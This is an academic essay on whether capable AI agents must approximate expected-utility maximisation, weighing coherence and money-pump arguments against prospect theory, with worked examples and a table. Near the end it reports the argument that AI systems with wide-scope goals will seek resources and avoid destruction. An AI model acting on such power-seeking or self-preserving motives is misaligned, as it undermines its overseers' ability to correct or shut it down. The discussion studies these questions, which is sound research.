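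## Must capable agents come close to maximising expected utility?

A language model that remembers its earlier trades might avoid a money pump without changing its preferences. But some AI safety researchers argue that any future AI capable enough to avoid exploitation will choose as if it maximised expected utility. If they are right, capable agents will not weight probabilities as prospect theory describes.

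### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that systems able to improve themselves will converge on a design from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He reasoned that such a system will find and remove weaknesses that make it lose resources for nothing, and that once none are left, it will choose as if it maximised expected utility. For risky choices he used a simplified version of Green's pump, although Green had claimed much less for it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea, and arguments of this kind are now usually called coherence arguments.

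The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, restates the argument so that each step is open to inspection. It concerns AI systems that can do cognitive work at least roughly as well as people, and it has three premises:

1. For each axiom of expected utility theory, a seller can impose a sure loss on some agents that violate it.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
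3. Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The first two premises lead to expected utility through a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), its choices maximise expected utility for some set of utilities and probabilities. The theorem concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent does not have to calculate anything. Bales rejects all three premises, but he thinks a weaker version of each may survive.

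### Which axioms a seller can enforce

Bales's objection to the first premise concerns continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to accept some small enough risk of C to get A instead of B. An agent that violates this might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same to avoid a risk of 0.1% or one in a billion. This looks unwise, but the penny does reduce the risk of C, so this is not a sure loss. Bales finds no money pump in the literature against agents that violate continuity. He suggests either dropping the axiom or keeping it as a simplifying assumption.

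This gap does not affect an agent with the 1992 median parameters. Its value and weighting functions have no jumps, so it satisfies continuity. It also satisfies completeness and transitivity as long as its reference point stays fixed. Only independence remains in dispute, and money pumps do exist against agents that violate it.

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or values them equally. Bales cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argues that money pumps cannot show that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Suppose an agent cannot compare a painting with a boat, even if $100 is added to either one. It might swap the painting for the boat and then pay $100 to swap back. But its preferences do not require the second swap. It can adopt a policy of never accepting anything that it likes less than an option it has already turned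 down. This policy prevents the loss without ever requiring the agent to choose against a preference.

The same policy can require an agent with prospect-theory preferences to act against its current preferences. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example holds the $4,000 plan and refuses to pay $50 to have the later offer withdrawn. If it then accepts $3,000 at the second stage, it ends up with a plan it liked less than the one it could have had for $50. Under the policy, it must therefore refuse the $3,000, even though it now prefers the $3,000 to the gamble. The owner of the painting never faces this conflict, because its preferences stay the same.

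Thornley's wider point does apply here. No theorem shows by itself that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. The representation theorem starts from the axioms and is not about exploitation, while a money pump needs assumptions about how an agent handles a series of choices. Dutch book theorems constrain only an agent's beliefs, and an agent with prospect-theory preferences can assign all the right probabilities.

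A defender of the coherence argument can reply that every theorem has conditions, and then state them. If the conditions include completeness and transitivity, the objection about the painting and the boat no longer applies. This is a good reply here, because agents with prospect-theory preferences meet both conditions. Bales also suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how a system behaves. But neither reply removes the assumptions about series of choices, which an agent that violates independence can reject.

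### From exploitable to expected utility

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates a theorem that goes back to the economist Peter Hammond. It applies to agents whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms and who meet two further conditions:

- They treat a lottery that resolves in stages as equal to a single draw with the same final odds.
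- They consider only what can still happen, and ignore risks they have already survived.

Such an agent always wants to carry out its original plan if and only if it satisfies independence.

An agent that violates independence must therefore do one of three things. It can let its choices depart from the plan it would have liked best, as naive and sophisticated agents do. It can take the past into account, as committed agents do. Or it can care about the stages of a lottery for their own sake, as the agent in Dillenberger's model does.

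Only the first of these leads to the pumps, since an agent that commits to a plan and knows the offers in advance suffers no sure loss. The second premise, even if true, would therefore show only that capable agents keep to their plans or have preferences that satisfy independence. To conclude that they come close to maximising expected utility, one also has to show that capable agents cannot keep to their plans, or that something is wrong with doing so.

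### Changing the preferences or keeping to the plan

An agent that wants to protect itself can choose between these two remedies. Suppose it could redesign itself or build a successor to act on its behalf. Bales points out that an agent with circular preferences would have a reason not to give its successor consistent preferences, because the successor would then pay for swaps that the original agent thinks make things worse.

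The point is even clearer for an agent with the 1992 median parameters, which values the second ticket, a 1% chance of $3,979, at $148. A successor with the same value function but undistorted probabilities would value the ticket at about $21 and sell it for $25, a loss of more than $120 by the original agent's standards. A successor that kept the distorted weights and stuck to its plans would always carry out the plan that the original agent likes best. An agent free to choose between them should choose the second, so self-improvement need not lead to expected-utility maximisation.

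Developers will do much of the work of building AI systems, and they may have aims other than making them maximise expected utility. Bales describes three pressures that make AI systems more capable: the efforts of developers, the survival of the most capable systems, and the use of AI to improve later AI. All three select mainly for results, so they would favour any change that stopped a costly reversal, whether it altered how the system weighed probabilities or only made it better at carrying out plans.

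Keeping to plans can make an agent's choices depend on options it no longer has. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, gives an example with the 1992 weights. A coin toss leads to one of two choices, each between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100. Taking the $40 on both sides scores 25.7, gambling on both sides scores 24.2, and doing one of each scores 23.9. The agent therefore plans to take the $40 whichever way the coin lands. If the $40 were available only on heads, the best plan would be to gamble on both sides. So after seeing heads, an agent that keeps to its best plan must know what it could have chosen on tails before it can decide.

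Wakker calls this way of choosing intractable because each decision depends on everything that might have happened but didn't. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore those possibilities and work backwards from the last decision. This seems to me a better argument for expected utility than the money pumps, but it is an argument from convenience, and Bales notes that maximising expected utility exactly is itself computationally intractable if an agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world.

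An agent also has to keep to its plan when tempted to abandon it. Etchart-Vincent draws on the psychologist George Ainslie's idea of private rules, rules that people make for themselves and that work only as long as the person never breaks them. Someone who gives in once has less reason to expect to resist the next time, so each decision to give in undermines the whole rule. This would give the agent a present reason to refuse the $3,000 if it expects to need the rule again, but not in a single game that it will never repeat.

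### Who would run the pump?

The second premise also depends on how much an agent loses by remaining exploitable. Bales argues that the losses are usually small. Running a pump takes knowledge, motive and means, and even someone with all three will rarely find it the easiest way to exploit an agent. Fraudsters lie, investors use better information, and employers and governments use their power. Satisfying the axioms protects nobody from these methods. An agent might do better to spend effort on understanding the stock market than on removing violations of the axioms.

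Bales also gives examples of successful institutions that remain exploitable. Company boards often decide by majority vote, even though three directors with consistent preferences can produce a circular one between them. One pair may prefer X to Y, a second pair Y to Z, and the third pair Z to X. Democracies face something similar when governments change. There is even some evidence that intelligence works against consistency, since many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. Bales offers these as reasons for doubt, not as proof. The comparison with boards is loose, because a board is several people and has reasons to vote that a single agent lacks.

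The usual reply is that an agent can lose in the same way without an exploiter, as Bales acknowledges. Suppose a firm has a 25% chance of getting a building permit. If it gets one, it can build a safe design that earns $3,000 or a risky one with an 80% chance of earning $4,000. It has already prepared the safe design. With the preferences in the two-stage example, it would spend $50 now to prepare the risky design instead, then $700 to change back if it got the permit. It would end up poorer than if it had kept the safe design throughout, whether or not it got the permit. No one need be trying to exploit the firm, since the money might only cover the engineers' time.

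The reply is correct but incomplete, because natural costs do not adjust to what the agent will pay. If the first redesign cost $60, the firm would not pay for it. A seller can find the highest price the agent will accept, whereas an agent without an opponent loses only when the costs happen to be low enough. Bales concludes that such cases justify only a limited immunity, which is likely to arise naturally. Only the possibility of an opponent who could target any weakness supports the claim that capable agents will have no weaknesses.

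AI systems may face more capable opponents than people do. Bales mentions that someone might gain access to a system's source code. Anyone who could run a copy could privately offer it thousands of lotteries, measure its weighting curve and look for the best pump before approaching the original. A seller dealing with a person has to learn from a few choices, and the person may notice. But developers could run the same tests first.

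Bales ends up with a weaker second premise, that the pressures on AI systems are likely to push them to avoid exploitation, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. A system that met only this standard could trade familiar lotteries consistently and still reverse its plans in a game it had never seen.

### How close is "approximately"?

The weaker conclusion that capable agents come close to maximising expected utility needs a measure of closeness. In the two-ticket example, the size of the sure loss can serve as one, because it depends on how much the agent distorts probabilities. In the table below, the first ticket always gives a 10% chance of $1,000. The second gives a 1% chance of a prize that varies so that the agent always values the two tickets equally. The exponent of the value function stays at 0.88.

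| Weighting parameter | Prize on second ticket | Value of coin toss between tickets | Value of either ticket | Sure loss as share of sum given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | $3,979 | $185 | $148 | 20% |
| 0.80 | $7,472 | $126 | $111 | 12% |
| 0.90 | $10,172 | $97 | $91 | 6% |
| 0.95 | $11,814 | $84 | $82 | 3% |
| 1 | about $13,700 | $73 | $73 | 0% |

The loss shrinks steadily as the parameter approaches 1, and from 0.80 onwards, halving the distance to 1 roughly halves the loss. But a seller can repeat this pump, so even a small distortion can be expensive. At a parameter of 0.90, ten rounds would take almost half of the agent's money.

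A little reluctance to trade would stop the pump in that case. Suppose the agent accepts a trade only if the new option is worth at least 4% more to it than the old one. At 0.90 it would give up no more than about $93 for the coin toss and would want more than $94 for its ticket, so the seller could not make a profit. At 0.61 the same reluctance would reduce the loss only from 20% to about 13%. An agent can therefore keep some distortion and still be safe from this pump, and the pressure to remove the rest may disappear well before the agent maximises expected utility.

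The economists Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon*, measure closeness in another way. They allow independence to fail by a small amount, ε. If an agent values two lotteries equally, and both are mixed with the same third lottery, the agent may stop valuing the mixtures equally, but changing one of the mixing probabilities by less than ε must restore the balance. They prove that the agent's preferences then have a utility function u that lies close to an expected-utility function ℓ:

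> largest difference between u and ℓ < (number of possible prizes)² × ε

Both functions run from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. An option that is best according to ℓ is therefore nearly best according to u.

They introduce the idea with the $3,000 and $4,000 lotteries from the two-stage example, but use milder estimates of the prospect-theory parameters than the 1992 medians. Their agent violates independence because it takes the sure $3,000 but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Raising the 25% to 27% is enough to remove the violation. With the 1992 medians, the chance would have to rise to about 33%, so an agent with those parameters is much further from satisfying independence.

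The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. With three prizes and ε equal to 0.02, the difference could be almost 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten prizes the bound is 2, which excludes nothing on that scale. The actual difference can be much smaller. For lotteries that offer only the best prize or the worst, Chambers and Echenique find that their agent's utility stays within about 0.1 of the straight line of an expected-utility maximiser. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for the 1992 weighting curve and 0.03 for one with a parameter of 0.90.

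Chambers and Echenique show that an agent that almost satisfies independence is near an expected-utility maximiser, but they give no reason why an agent should almost satisfy it. *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) comes closer to giving one. It considers agents that follow Machina's rule and so still take into account risks they have already survived. If such an agent's preferences are differentiable, which roughly means that small changes in a lottery change its value almost linearly, then its preferences after an unlikely event are close to those of an expected-utility maximiser, and they get closer as the event becomes less likely.

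The reason is that a choice after an unlikely event affects only a small part of the lottery that the agent faced at the start. Suppose the agent values money linearly and uses the 1992 weights. An event with a tiny probability lets it choose a prize, and otherwise it gets a random amount spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Its choice of prize barely affects the rank of any other outcome, so each possible prize x makes a fixed contribution in proportion to

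> 1 − w⁺(1 − x/10,000)

This is 0.466 for $3,000 and 0.526 for $4,000. An 80% chance of $4,000 contributes 0.8 × 0.526 = 0.421, so the agent takes the $3,000. It makes every choice after this event as if these numbers were utilities. If the other amounts were spread between $0 and $5,000 instead, the numbers would be 0.630 and 0.739. The agent would again be close to maximising expected utility, but with a different utility function. To predict its choices, an observer would therefore have to know what else could have happened.

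The condition about differentiability matters for prospect theory because the 1992 curve is infinitely steep at a probability of zero. In the two-stage example, the agent gets nothing if the game ends early, so when the second stage is very unlikely, the agent's weights come from this part of the curve. As the probability p shrinks, the weights approach p^0.61 and don't become linear in p. If the second ticket's prize is $4,934, the agent will value each ticket at about $203 and a coin toss between them at about $247, however unlikely the event that led to this choice, so in this setting it never comes close to maximising expected utility.

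Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, shows more generally that an agent's preferences at different points of a decision problem can be consistent with one another without converging to expected utility. They must still agree with expected utility along one indifference curve, a set of lotteries that the agent values equally.

Border and Segal's result is about agents that already keep to their plans, so it doesn't support the idea that exploitation pushes agents towards expected utility. But it suggests that committed agents may come closer to expected utility when each choice is a small part of a larger whole. Suppose the agent with the 1992 medians must choose a thousand times between $147 and ticket 1, with all the draws at the end. If it judges each choice separately, it takes the ticket every time, because it values the ticket at $148. It then receives about $100,000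 on average instead of a sure $147,000. If it decides at the start how many tickets to take in total, it takes exactly one. On top of almost $147,000 in sure money, one ticket adds about $186 in value and two add about $310, so the second ticket adds only about $124, less than the $147 the agent would give up for it.

The agent's average loss falls from $47,000 to $47, although its weighting curve has not changed. An observer who saw only these thousand choices would conclude that the agent nearly maximised expected value. The reduction depends on how many decisions the agent can plan at once, which may well grow with its capabilities. The reduction would disappear if the agent treated every new conversation or customer as a separate problem.

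### What the conclusion predicts

Bales's objection to the third premise is that any behaviour can maximise expected utility. He imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look circular, but it could still be maximising expected utility if it wants a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and values each swap at more than a penny. More generally, one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The agent then maximises expected utility by definition, but this doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

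The same redescription applies to the agent in the two-stage example. If its utility attaches to whole histories, it may have wanted to make both swaps and pay both fees. Under this description the agent does not violate independence, but it has not suffered a loss either, because it spent its money on something it wanted.

The coherence argument therefore has to use one description of outcomes throughout. If outcomes are whole histories, agents can always be redescribed as expected-utility maximisers, but then no series of trades is clearly a mistake. If outcomes are final sums of money, the two trades are a mistake and expected utility excludes some behaviour. I think the second option keeps the argument from being trivial, but it assumes that the agent cares only about final sums of money, which money pumps cannot establish.

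Bales similarly concludes that a useful model must limit the utility functions an AI system might have, based on evidence about such systems. That evidence might come from research on current training methods, if future systems are developed from those methods, or from a general argument that successful agents have fairly simple goals. If those goals also have a wide scope, such as winning as many games of chess as possible with no limit on time or place, the system is likely to want resources and to avoid destruction, because both would help it win more games. Bales suspects that people may learn more from these facts about goals than from the mathematical form of expected utility.

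Prospect theory supports his suspicion. An agent with prospect-theory preferences also prefers more money to less, and it will choose a plan that gives it a better chance of reaching every sum. When more resources simply improve its chances in this way, it will seek them just as an expected-utility maximiser would. Concerns about power-seeking AI systems therefore do not depend on those systems satisfying independence.

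Independence matters more for predicting which risks an agent will take. An observer who sees an expected-utility maximiser take the $3,000 at the second stage of the two-stage game can infer that it also preferred the $3,000 plan at the start. To infer this about an agent with prospect-theory preferences, the observer would also need to know its weighting curve, whether it keeps to its plans, and how many of its choices it considers together.
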